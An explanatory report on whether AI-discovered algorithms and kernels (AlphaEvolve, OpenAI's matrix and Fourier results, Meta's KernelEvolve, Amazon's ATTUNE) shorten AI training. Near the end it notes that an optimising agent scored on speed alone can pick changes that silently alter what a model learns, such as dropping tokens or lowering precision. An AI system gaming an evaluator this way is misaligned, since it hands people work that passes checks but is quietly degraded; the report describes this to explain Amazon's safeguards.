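Suppose a developer cuts each large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and uses the new method once. It needs 48 block products, while two levels of Strassen's method need 49, so it saves about 2% of them. If a training run already used Strassen's method for all its matrix multiplications and spent 60% of its time on them, the new method would save at most 1.2% of training time, before counting extra additions and data movement. The saving compounds if the developer applies the method again inside each block. Six levels would take a matrix 4,096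 numbers wide down to single numbers and save 12% of the multiplications, but AI chips process such small blocks very inefficiently. These estimates assume a version of the method that uses only real numbers, as language models do. A version that needed complex numbers would save nothing, because each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

Standard training software does not use Strassen's method, however, even though the method dates from 1969 and developers spend heavily on faster training. Strassen's method reduces the ordinary 64 multiplications to 49, a saving of 23%, and AlphaEvolve's reduces them to 48, a saving of 25%. Developers have mostly left the first 23% unused, which is good reason to doubt that the last two percentage points will matter. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from separate work on how a kernel divides up the ordinary multiplications.

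The main obstacle is memory traffic. Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions of whole blocks at each level, and each one may require the chip to fetch two blocks from memory and write one back. For two BF16 matrices 8,192 numbers wide, one level of the method saves one block product, which would take an H100 about 0.17 milliseconds at its best practical speed. The H100's main memory carries about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the 18 additions and subtractions take about 0.54 milliseconds if they all go through it. Strassen's method would then be about 27% slower overall than ordinary multiplication. Engineers can merge some of the additions into the multiplication kernel, but this makes the kernel more complicated. The chip's matrix units also work on blocks of fixed sizes, so oddly shaped or very small pieces leave them partly idle. Adding and subtracting blocks before multiplying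 them also increases rounding errors, which are a growing problem as training moves to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Theorists study how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. To multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, the ordinary method needs about *n*³ multiplications and Strassen's needs about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest exponent that any method can approach. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Gasarch, 2026) traces how slowly the best known value fell after 1990, from 2.376 to 2.371177 in August 2026. An AI-based optimiser from Google DeepMind set the last of these records. Two months later OpenAI released a proof that 2.25 is possible, and on 24 November it proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

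This result is the most closely related to AI training of the mathematical results of 2026, since matrix multiplication takes up half or more of many training runs. At a width of 4,096, *n*^2.25 is 512 times smaller than *n*³, but these formulas leave out a constant factor, which can be huge. OpenAI's October proof showed that such a method exists but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that works with ordinary integers and has an exponent as close to 2.25 as desired. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are so large that it is faster only for matrices bigger than anyone will ever need.

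Pass does not put a number on them, but even constants far smaller than "enormous" suggests would make the method impractical. If the new method needed a million times *n*^2.25 multiplications, it would beat the ordinary method only for matrices more than 100 million numbers wide. A square matrix of that width has 10¹⁶ entries, 10,000 times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The matrices in real models are typically thousands or tens of thousands of numbers wide.

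The lower bound does little to limit future discovery systems either. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) reports that any method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The computer-checked version of the proof covers the exponent but not the constant 1/2. For *n* = 4,096, the minimum is 67 million and the ordinary method uses 69 billion, so the bound does not rule out a thousandfold reduction. A practical method that halved the time spent on matrix multiplication would cut training time by 25% to 35% in runs like those timed earlier. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, that equals three to five months of progress. Nobody has such a method, and Maier expects the proof to change nothing in practical computing.

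### Fourier transforms and integer multiplication

The Fourier transform converts a list of *n* samples, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. Since 1965 programs have used the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes about *n* log *n* operations. The transform also helps multiply very long integers. Vitalik Buterin explains in *What AI math is like* (2026) that a computer treats the digits of each number as samples, transforms both lists, multiplies the transformed lists point by point, transforms the result back and carries the digits.

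On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released algorithms for the Fourier transform and integer multiplication that take *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps instead of *n* log *n*, where ε is tiny. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives ε as 10⁻¹³ for the Fourier transform. For integer multiplication, ε was originally 2⁻¹⁸², according to *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). Gasarch gives 2⁻⁸², but the decimal form of the exponent in Harvey's paper matches 2⁻¹⁸². By 25 October outside contributors had raised ε for integer multiplication to 2⁻¹⁴·³⁸, about 0.00005, and verified the algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

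Harvey, who helped develop the earlier *n* log *n* algorithm for integers, considers even the first version a gigantic improvement. For large enough numbers, a saving of any fixed power of log *n* is greater than all the savings mathematicians had made since 1971. This is a sensible way to measure theoretical progress, but the numbers have to be very large. The integer algorithm arranges its data on a grid with many dimensions and transforms along all of them at once, which turns much of the work into copies of a simpler operation, the Walsh transform. It can skip a few steps by combining the copies, but this helps only if the grid has many dimensions and there is a huge number of copies.

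Other contributors later raised ε for the Fourier transform to 0.00302, and Yao and Liu (2026) added about six billionths in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*. Their construction combines a basic unit with itself 11,640 times, which affects the hidden constants. OpenAI's result of 24 November goes much further, proving that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough and that no method can do substantially better. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the method processes many inputs together, uses a polynomial to predict nearly all the outputs, and corrects the few it gets wrong.

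The table shows how much each formula would save on a million samples if its hidden constant were the same as the FFT's.

| Result for the Fourier transform | Operations, up to a constant | Saving at *n* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| FFT, 1965 | *n* log *n* | baseline |
| OpenAI, 6 October 2026 | *n*(log *n*)^(1−10⁻¹³) | 3 parts in 10 trillion |
| Follow-up work, November 2026 | *n*(log *n*)^0.997 | 0.9% |
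| OpenAI, 24 November 2026 | about *n*√(log *n*) | 78%, a factor of 4.5 |

The constants almost certainly differ. If the November method's constant were ten times the FFT's, the two methods would need the same number of operations at about 10³⁰ samples, far more than the trillions of tokens in a training run. The count also treats each weighted sum of two numbers as one operation, allows weights of any size, and ignores data movement and memory use. Maier points out that these last two dominate the running time of real FFT programs.

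Standard language models do not use the Fourier transform in training, so even a practical version would not shorten their training. Some experimental models do use it, in place of attention, to combine information across long texts with about *n* log *n* operations. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023), in *FlashFFTConv*, found that these models still ran more slowly than well-optimised transformers, largely because the fast Fourier transform makes poor use of the chip. They rewrote the calculation to suit the chip's matrix units, which made this step up to 7.9 times as fast as in the common PyTorch software and whole models up to 4.4 times as fast. Both gains are larger than the November formula could offer for a text of 8,192 tokens, where it would speed up the transform alone by at most a factor of 3.6, ignoring constant factors.

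Faster multiplication of long integers is even less relevant to training, which mostly multiplies numbers of 4 to 16 bits in circuits built into the chip. The new algorithm saves time only on integers of astronomical length. No developer appears to have reported a training speedup from either the Fourier or the integer results. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of anything in OpenAI's October release.

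Aaronson nevertheless expects some of the ideas to be useful once mathematicians understand them, and the pace of the Fourier results somewhat supports that view. In October, Cook wrote that the first result had no practical value "for now", but wondered whether the tiny saving would grow. Within seven weeks, ε had gone from 10⁻¹³ to about one half. However, this progress was only in the exponent. The November paper includes no implementation or explicit constants for its method, so nobody yet knows at what input size the method would outperform the FFT.

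## AlphaEvolve's reported speedups at Google

Novikov and colleagues' 2025 white paper describes four engineering projects in which Google used AlphaEvolve on its own software and chips. Google links only one of them to shorter training, a 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | What the evaluator measured | Gain | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing tile sizes in a Gemini kernel | Rule written by experts | Running time on TPUs | 23% faster on average | Yes |
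| Attention code for a model on GPUs | Code optimised by a compiler | Running time | 32% for the kernel, 15% for the steps around it | Not stated |
| Formula for assigning jobs to machines | Formula already in production | Simulated use of Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Yes |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Highly optimised design | Area and power | No figure | Adopted for a later chip |

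### The tiling rule for Gemini

The Gemini kernel multiplies two matrices on a TPU, tile by tile, and the tile size determines how much data the chip must fetch from main memory. To multiply two *t* × *t* tiles, the chip fetches 2*t*² numbers and performs *t*³ multiplications, or *t*/2 per number fetched. Doubling *t* therefore halves the data fetched over the whole matrix multiplication.

However, bigger tiles take up more of the chip's small, fast working memory, and they may not divide the matrix evenly. For example, a matrix 4,608 numbers wide fills four and a half tiles of width 1,024. If the kernel pads out the fifth tile, 10% of its arithmetic is on padding. Tiles 512 wide fit exactly but need about twice the memory traffic.

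Google's engineers had already written code that picks a tile size for any matrix shape. AlphaEvolve rewrote that code and left the multiplication itself alone, so a bad candidate could slow the kernel down without making its answers wrong. To score the candidates, the team automatically collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users were working with. AlphaEvolve used half of these shapes in its search, timing each candidate on real TPUs. The team held back the other half to test whether the winning code also worked on shapes not used in the search.

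The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. Google put the rule into production, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

### What the two figures leave open

The 23% speedup is measured against a general rule written by experts. The white paper does not compare the new rule with the slower alternative of searching separately for each shape, so the result does not show how close the new rule comes to the best possible tiling.

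The white paper also does not explain how the team calculated the average. If they weighted every shape equally, and the shapes with the largest speedups were rare in practice, the kernel's total running time fell by less than that average. The kernel would then account for more of Gemini's training time than the roughly 5% calculated earlier.

It is also unclear whether Google timed full training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share of the running time. Calculating it is less reliable, as Tao's group found when it hid most of the communication in a run and gained only 1%. Still, a 1% cut is plausible for a kernel of this kind, and Google was in a good position to check it after putting the rule into production.

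Google has not named the Gemini model whose training AlphaEvolve sped up. AlphaEvolve used two earlier models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. One generation of Gemini may therefore have made the next cheaper to train, but nobody outside Google can relate the saving to the size or cost of a particular run without knowing which model was trained.

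It is also unclear whether the gain carried over to later chips. Google Cloud has since announced an eighth generation of TPUs, the 8t and 8i. If a new chip has more fast memory or differently shaped multiplication units, the best tile sizes change, and a rule tuned for the old chip may lose some of its advantage. The test on held-back shapes doesn't measure this, because those shapes came from the same users and the team timed them on the chips then in use. Google could run the search again for each new chip, and Novikov and colleagues say that faster kernel design for new hardware was one of their aims, but they have not published a result for another generation of chips.

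### Faster attention for a model already in use

AlphaEvolve's largest percentage gain was in attention, but that gain is not part of the 1%. It was for a transformer that Google runs at large scale for inference, which means using a trained model to produce answers. This transformer runs on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes, while the kernel behind the 1% runs on TPUs.

A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, turns Google's fairly readable FlashAttention code into a series of increasingly detailed intermediate versions. AlphaEvolve edited these versions directly. Engineers rarely do this, because the format is meant for debugging and the compiler has already optimised the code heavily. Unlike a new tiling rule, these edits can change the code's output, so the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original code's on random inputs. Human experts then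 confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. In their announcement, Novikov and colleagues report the kernel speedup as "up to 32.5%". "Up to" usually means the best of several results, but the white paper describes only one configuration, so 32% and 32.5% probably refer to the same measurement.

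The kernel took 24% less time and the surrounding steps took 13% less, so attention as a whole took 13% to 24% less time, depending on the kernel's share of it. If a model spends a fifth of its inference time on attention, inference would take 2.6% to 4.8% less time. Neither account reports that Google put the new code into use. The white paper mentions only the potential to build such improvements into compilers.

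Faster inference shortens training when a model generates its own training samples. In reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. As an invented example, suppose producing the attempts takes 60% of a run's time, and attention takes a fifth of that. A gain like Google's would then shorten the run by 1.6% to 2.9%, more than the tiling rule saved.

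That calculation assumes that the rest of the run waits for the samples. Some developers generate samples on one group of chips while another group trains. Faster generation then helps only if the training chips had been waiting for samples or the developer can move chips from one job to the other. Google has not reported using the new attention code in this way. The code was for GPUs, so it would not transfer directly to training on TPUs. Even a TPU version would help ordinary pretraining less, because most of the arithmetic in attention happens in the backward pass, which inference does not need.

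### Scheduling and chip design

The 0.7% figure refers to Google's computing as a whole. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, tries to avoid stranding resources. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job even if half of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve improved the formula that Borg uses to rank the machines able to run a job. If the job needs a share *c* of a machine's free processors and a share *m* of its free memory, the new formula is

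score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job uses up processors and memory at the same rate. For example, a job might need 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, it needs a quarter of each, and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, it needs half of the processors but only a tenth of the memory, and the score is −5.8. Borg would prefer the first machine, which avoids leaving the second with plenty of memory and few processors to use it.

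The evaluator was a simulator that used historical records of Google's jobs and machines. The new formula outperformed the one in production on more recent records that the search had not used. Google then deployed it across its fleet, where measurements confirmed the simulated gain, and by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. This makes the 0.7% the best supported of Google's figures. However, the formula considers only processors and memory, not AI chips, so the recovered capacity probably does little to speed up Gemini's training.

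AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the design code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, with the aim of reducing area and power. Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. This result is weaker than the others because, according to the white paper, design tools used at a later stage had independently found the same improvement. The announcement does not mention those tools. The finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, although finding the change earlier may have saved some design work.

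Pushmeet Kohli, then DeepMind's head of science, cited the chip and scheduling work in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* and described the system's impact as substantial. The measurements support this for scheduling, but Google has not published enough to judge the impact of the chip work.

### Months or weeks of engineering

Google reports that the search for a tiling rule saved engineering time as well as producing a faster kernel. The white paper says AlphaEvolve replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments, while the announcement, from the same week, says it replaced weeks of expert effort. If the automated search took five days, three months of work would be about 18 times as long, but three weeks only about four times as long. Neither account says whether the days include the time people spent writing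 the evaluator, collecting the shapes and checking the result.

A quick search also helps because a better kernel speeds up only the training that remains. If hand-tuning starts at the same time as a three-month run and takes three months, it finishes too late to help that run. A search that takes a few days can speed up almost the whole run.

Outsiders have little information about the effort behind these speedups. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) found the gains at Google impressive but could not evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had disclosed too little and partly because he is not an expert in these areas. He asked the team to publish the human time, the number of attempts with different settings and the computing resources behind both its successes and its failures.

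Davis made this request mainly with the mathematical problems in mind, but failures matter at least as much for kernels. The white paper reports one improved Gemini kernel but not how many others the team tried. The 23% gain would be a poor guide to the gain on the next kernel if the team tried twenty and described the one that improved most, but it is much more encouraging if the team tried only one.

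### What a 1% cut is worth

The announcement mentions considerable savings but gives no amount, and Google's accounts of AlphaEvolve omit the cost of the Gemini run, so an estimate has to assume the run's size. In the earlier example with rented H100 chips, $1 million bought about 7 × 10²³ operations at 40% utilisation. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million and a run of 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. Frontier runs plausibly fall in this range, where a 1% cut would save between $1.4 million and $14 million per run.

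Google's own saving may be smaller, because it pays less for computation than a customer who rents chips. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100, counting the price of the chips but not electricity or buildings. If the whole cost fell by the same factor, the saving would be about $240,000 to $2.4 million per run. But if Google is short of chips, it may value the freed time at more than it cost, since another team can use it.

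Besides final training runs, a laboratory's research computing includes many smaller models trained to test ideas, and some abandoned runs. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on research computing, a fifth of it on final runs. Cutting only the final runs by 1% would save $2 million, or 0.2% of the budget. If the kernel shortened all the other work by the same proportion, the total saving would be $10 million. The actual saving would probably lie in between, because small models use differently shaped matrices and may spend more or less of their time in this kernel.

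Google has not disclosed what the search cost, but it was probably cheap in comparison. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates. Timing 5,000 of them for six minutes each on a chip that costs $2 an hour would cost $1,000. At 100 chip-hours each, which Novikov and colleagues consider practical, evaluating them would cost $1 million. A single matrix multiplication takes a small fraction of a second, so the actual cost was probably near the lower figure. The language model's proposals and the engineers' time would add to that, but the search very likely paid for itself within one large training run.

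In most of these cases, the engineering time is worth less than the computation. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work cost $125,000 and three weeks cost about $29,000, so it makes little difference to the total which of Google's two accounts we use. The difference matters more if skilled kernel engineers are scarce, because they can spend the saved months on other kernels.

### Google's results since 2025

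In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said that the system had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into the chip. The update gives no figures for the area, power or time the circuit saves. Novikov and colleagues also reported that AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies (the rules for which data to discard when a fast memory is full) in two days, whereas earlier efforts had taken people months.

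Two further results concern storage and do not shorten AI training directly. AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification by 20% in Spanner, Google's database, so Spanner writes less data to storage for each request. Insights from AlphaEvolve also led to new compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller.

The 9% probably comes from work that Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail in *Magellan*. They used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for inlining, in which a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Across more than ten of Google's programs, the new rule made the compiled files 8.79% smaller on average than the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. But Google already had a neural network that made the same decisions and achieved 8.52%, so the new rule made the files only about 0.3% smaller than the network did. One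 advantage of the new rule is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can read and maintain. The 23% speedup for Gemini's kernel might also be smaller against a stronger baseline, but Google has only published a comparison with the experts' rule.

Improving speed was harder than reducing size. Chen and colleagues tested inlining rules on a large program that engineers had already optimised with the best available methods. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving while its best rule was still 2.4% slower than LLVM's. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM's rule after about a week of searching from scratch. It succeeded, by 0.61%, only when the team started it from the older model's best rule. People had refined LLVM's rule for decades, which may be why AlphaEvolve gained so much less here than on the Gemini kernel.

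The same group also tried AlphaEvolve on two problems closer to AI training, using XLA, the compiler that prepares Google's AI models for its chips. In one, AlphaEvolve wrote rules for choosing among equivalent versions of a calculation that scored 7% better than hand-designed rules. In the other, it worked on how to divide a model among TPUs, and after a week its solution was comparable to the top entries in a public contest. Both evaluators relied on estimates instead of timing a model on real chips, so these results are not yet evidence of faster training.

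Google does not appear to have published a newer figure for Gemini. In December 2025 Google Cloud was still citing the 23% and 1% figures, and the May 2026 update gave no training figure for Gemini. When Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, repeated the infrastructure results from May and added reports from outside customers. A much larger cut in Gemini's training time would have been good advertising, so its absence is some evidence that Google had none to report, though only weak evidence, because Google also has reason to keep the details of its training from competitors.

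## Speedups reported by other companies

Other companies report much larger gains than the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The payments company Klarna and the scientific software company Schrödinger use AlphaEvolve, while Meta and Amazon have built their own discovery systems.

| Company | Workload | Baseline | Speedup in training | Speedup in inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Transformer trained on payment records | Klarna's earlier code | 2× | No figure |
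| Schrödinger | Models of the forces between atoms | Earlier code, partly simple loops | About 4× | About 4× |
| Meta | Ads model on Meta's own chips | Not stated | Over 1.25× | No figure |
| Meta | Recommendation model on AMD chips | Attention kernel that ran poorly on AMD | 1.25× | No figure |
| Meta | Andromeda ads model on Nvidia chips | Compiled code and vendors' kernels | No figure | Over 1.6× |
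| Amazon | Nine post-training jobs for language models | Settings tuned by Amazon's experts | 1.7× per chip on average | No figure |

One plausible explanation is that experts had already put a lot of work into Google's kernel and much less into most of this other code. If so, developers of frontier models, who tune their training code heavily, should expect gains closer to Google's.

### Klarna and Schrödinger

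In May 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reported that AlphaEvolve had doubled the training speed of one of Klarna's largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Klarna's engineers as saying that the search took three weeks, covered nearly 6,000 candidates and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a short biography of the data scientist who led the project, mentions models trained on billions of payment events. None of these accounts describes the original code or gives its utilisation.

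The size of the gain suggests that the original code was slow. If it had run at 40% of the chips' peak, doubling its speed in the same number format would have brought it to 80%, which is about the most an H100 achieves on matrix multiplication alone. So either the code started well below 40%, or part of the gain came from switching to a lower-precision format.

An anonymous blog post (2026) that retells Klarna's account describes the model as already well optimised, but its list of early improvements begins with mixed precision (doing much of the arithmetic in a shorter number format) and moving data to the chips while they compute. Later candidates held running statistics on the GPU until the end instead of repeatedly sending them to the main processor. If this second-hand account is accurate, much of the doubling came from techniques that frontier developers already use.

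More is known about Schrödinger's starting code. The company trains neural networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces between atoms. In *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve*, Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026) trace the main delay to the Ewald summation, a calculation of long-range effects between atoms. Schrödinger's code often calculated these one piece at a time in simple loops. AlphaEvolve replaced the loops with batches of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. The rewrite took some invention because there was no standard way to do this for the Ewald summation, but simple loops are a weak baseline on a GPU.

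The score, the inverse of the running time, rose from 7.9 to nearly 30, a factor of 3.8, which is probably the source of the reported 4× speedup. Sanu and Nawalgaria report the 4× for training and inference as a whole, but do not make clear whether the evaluator timed a full training step or only the summation. If it timed only the summation, and the summation took half of each step, training would have become 1.6 times as fast. Schrödinger plans to try AlphaEvolve on custom GPU kernels next, to test whether it can beat code that people have optimized by hand.

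### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta's system writes kernels, mainly for the models that select and rank advertisements. The paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) explains why Meta wanted to automate this work. The company often has more than 1,500 such models in use, on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of chip. Meta has over 8,000 kernels in Triton, a popular language for writing them, so tuning them all by hand for a single type of chip would take one expert roughly 300 to 1,200 years. Most have therefore probably had little expert attention.

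An engineer specifies an operation and a chip, and a language model writes candidate kernels. An evaluator checks each kernel's output against that of PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, and then times it. The score is the running time of PyTorch's compiled version divided by the candidate's, and a kernel that crashes or gives wrong results scores zero. The candidates form a tree, with each new kernel branching off from the one it modifies. The software picks promising kernels to develop further. It can show the language model the history of a kernel's ancestors or of other kernels with the same parent, or omit the history to encourage a fresh idea. The search ends when it reaches a target, stops improving or runs out of budget.

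The evaluator also identifies why a kernel is slow, for example because it is waiting for data from memory. The software then uses this diagnosis to look up advice in a library of chip manuals and earlier solutions. The library is essential for MTIA because Meta keeps the chip's design private and public language models were not trained on code for it.

Speedups over PyTorch on single kernels from Meta's products ranged from 1.2 to 17 times and depended heavily on the baseline. For example, one kernel performs a convolution, which slides a small window along a record of a user's actions. In the number format used for inference, it ran 2.30 times as fast on an H100 as PyTorch's ordinary version, but only 1.62 times as fast as a workaround that engineers commonly use. In the format used for training, the figures were 1.73 and 1.30.

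In inference, the kernel was 4.71 times as fast as the same workaround on the latest MTIA chip, which has less well-tuned software. That fits the idea that neglected code gains most. The AMD results fit it less well, because the kernel was only 1.06 and 1.25 times as fast on two AMD chips, even though AMD's software is generally considered less mature than Nvidia's.

Comparing two generations of MTIA is more convincing because the company and the operation were the same. The operation converts identification numbers into table positions before inference. On the older chip, where PyTorch lacked several of the necessary functions and had to send work to the main processor, KernelEvolve's version was up to 4.07 times as fast as PyTorch's. On the newer chip, which PyTorch supports better, it was at most 1.36 times as fast.

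The convolution kernel was also narrowly specialised. On the largest shape Meta had not tuned it for, the kernel took twice as long as the workaround in the inference format and about two and a half times as long in the training format. Meta switches back to the vendor's kernels in such cases. Google set a harder test for its Gemini tiling rule, which had to work on shapes held back from the search.

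### From faster kernels to faster training

Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) gives results for whole models. Inference throughput for Andromeda, an ads model on Nvidia chips, rose by over 60% compared with a version that already used compiled code and vendors' kernels. Training throughput for an unnamed ads model on MTIA rose by over 25%, equivalent to cutting training time by at least 20%, but the post does not identify the baseline.

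These gains are much smaller than the best kernel results, as Amdahl's law predicts. The 17-fold speedup was for the backward pass of a normalisation step on MTIA. If that step took 2% of training time, the new kernel would cut total training time by only 1.9%. Faster kernels may also fail when engineers combine them. In *FastKernels* (2026), a test of kernel-writing agents, 37% of the successful high-level kernels gave wrong results when they used lower-level kernels that the agents had also written.

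In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), also from Meta, an AI agent rewrote an attention kernel for recommendation models on AMD's MI350X chip. This cut the kernel's running time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and raised overall training throughput by 25%. The original kernel had taken twice as long on the AMD chip as on Nvidia's B200, largely because of a type of memory operation that is a known bottleneck in AMD's design. The new kernel on the AMD chip was 15% to 20% faster than the original on the B200.

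Meta's run became 20% shorter, twenty times the reduction that Google DeepMind (2025) reported for Gemini. The kernel's own time fell by 56%, so by Amdahl's law it must have taken about 36% of the run, compared with about 5% for Gemini's kernel. Meta's reduction was larger because its kernel took about seven times the share of the run and the agent removed about three times as large a fraction of the kernel's time. The weaker starting code can account for at most the factor of three.

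### Amazon's test on code with more expert attention

Amazon's results test the explanation more directly because the company applied one system to several starting points. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that speeds up training by adjusting settings, such as how to divide a model among chips, what to keep in memory and which existing kernels to use. The agent looks for the bottleneck, changes one setting or a few linked ones, and times a short run. It normally keeps the change only if throughput rises by more than 3%, since smaller differences could be noise.

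Fan and colleagues applied the system to four of Nvidia's benchmark recipes (complete sets of training settings) and to the strongest public recipes they could find for four other models. They ran the second group on different software from the original.

| Model | Source of the recipe | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Gain in training throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | Public, moved to other software | 3.2% | 8.5% | 164% |
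| GLM-4.5 | Public, moved to other software | 7.2% | 9.7% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Nvidia benchmark | 36.4% | 46.0% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Nvidia benchmark | 30.1% | 35.3% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Nvidia benchmark | 27.9% | 30.7% | 10% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Nvidia benchmark | 33.4% | 35.8% | 7% |

Llama 3.1 405B gained 6.8%, and the agent found no improvement for Mixtral-8x22B. Gains were modest on Nvidia's benchmark recipes, which the company has a strong incentive to make fast. The largest gain was for MiniMax-M2, which was running at only 3% of peak, though this partly reflects the test setup, which used half as many chips as the model's recipe specified.

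Llama 3.1 70B is an exception to this pattern. Among Nvidia's recipes, it started with the highest utilisation and gained the most. When Fan and colleagues reproduced that recipe, they came within 8% of Nvidia's published speed. If their version was 8% slower, the gain over Nvidia's own result was about 16%. They had developed the system on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS and given it lessons from earlier work on Nemotron, so it might do less well on an unfamiliar recipe of the same quality.

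The results from Amazon's own production jobs are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Amazon's experts had tuned those settings, yet the system raised throughput per chip 1.7× on average and up to 3.9×. "Expert-tuned" evidently covers a wide range, from a benchmark that a chip maker uses to advertise its products to one of many internal jobs. In the 3.9× case, the changes included using half as many chips and no longer offloading data to the main processor's memory. The whole job ran 1.95 times as fast, at about a quarter of the computing cost. These jobs were also post-training, so they are weak evidence about large pretraining runs.

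At a rate of 3× a year, a gain of 7% to 26% for a whole training run equals about 23 to 78 days of algorithmic progress, compared with 3.3 days for Gemini's 1%. Frontier developers would probably gain less, because they can assign a team to a single run for months, while Nvidia's recipes cover jobs on 8 to 64 chips. The search still takes little enough compute to be worth trying. For Llama 3.1 70B, it used 133 chip-hours, which the faster settings would save in about ten hours of training on 64 chips.

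Fan and colleagues also point out that scoring candidates on speed alone can reward changes that alter what the model learns. One setting for mixture-of-experts models speeds up training by dropping tokens when too many go to the same expert. Another appears to affect only communication but also lowers the precision with which the chips add up the changes to the parameters. The run completes normally in both cases. Amazon's system blocks changes known to alter learning in this way and rejects a candidate if its error on the first training step differs from the original's by more than 5%, although subtler faults can get through.

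### Selective reporting

Companies choose which results to publish. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius work for Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, and their article presents sixteen customers, all with positive experiences. Only Klarna and Schrödinger report faster AI training. If fifty customers had tried AlphaEvolve on their training code and 48 had gained nothing, the article could look the same. The two cases show that large gains are possible, but not how common they are.

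Meta's reports have a similar gap. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports a success rate above 80% across dozens of production kernels, which is more informative than a single example, but no average speedup for whole models. Meta's two training results are for two models, and the company has not disclosed how much of its computing those models use. If one of the models accounted for 1% of Meta's training computation, making its training 25% faster would save 0.2% of the total. Google's 0.7% saving from better scheduling is easier to interpret because it covers the company's whole fleet.

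Outsiders cannot rerun most of these tests because the code, data and models are private. Even Google may have a limited view of its customers' results, since AlphaEvolve's customers write the evaluators, run them on machines of their choice and send back the scores. Amazon, however, released its system and more than 60 verified recipes, so other engineers can check the results on public models, and it published the failure on Mixtral. Amazon's 1.7× average is less certain because it comes from private jobs on "three of the models it tunes", and Fan and colleagues do not explain how they chose those three.

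## Tests on single kernels

Companies choose their own programs and baselines when they report a speedup, so their figures are hard to compare. Public kernel benchmarks give every discovery system the same tasks, timer and baseline, and outsiders can usually rerun them. The speedups reported in 2026 still ranged from about 1.1 times to 11 times, and the choice of baseline explains much of that spread. All of these tests time kernels on their own, so by Amdahl's law the speedup for a whole training run would be smaller.

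### How a kernel benchmark works

A benchmark needs a reference program that defines the operation, a correctness check that compares a candidate's output with the reference's, a timer, and a baseline. The reference is often also the baseline, although programmers usually write it for clarity rather than speed.

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark from 2025, works this way. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 270 PyTorch problems, from single operations to complete models. Its baseline is PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time and normally writes each result to main memory before the next operation begins. A new kernel can beat this baseline just by combining several operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip.

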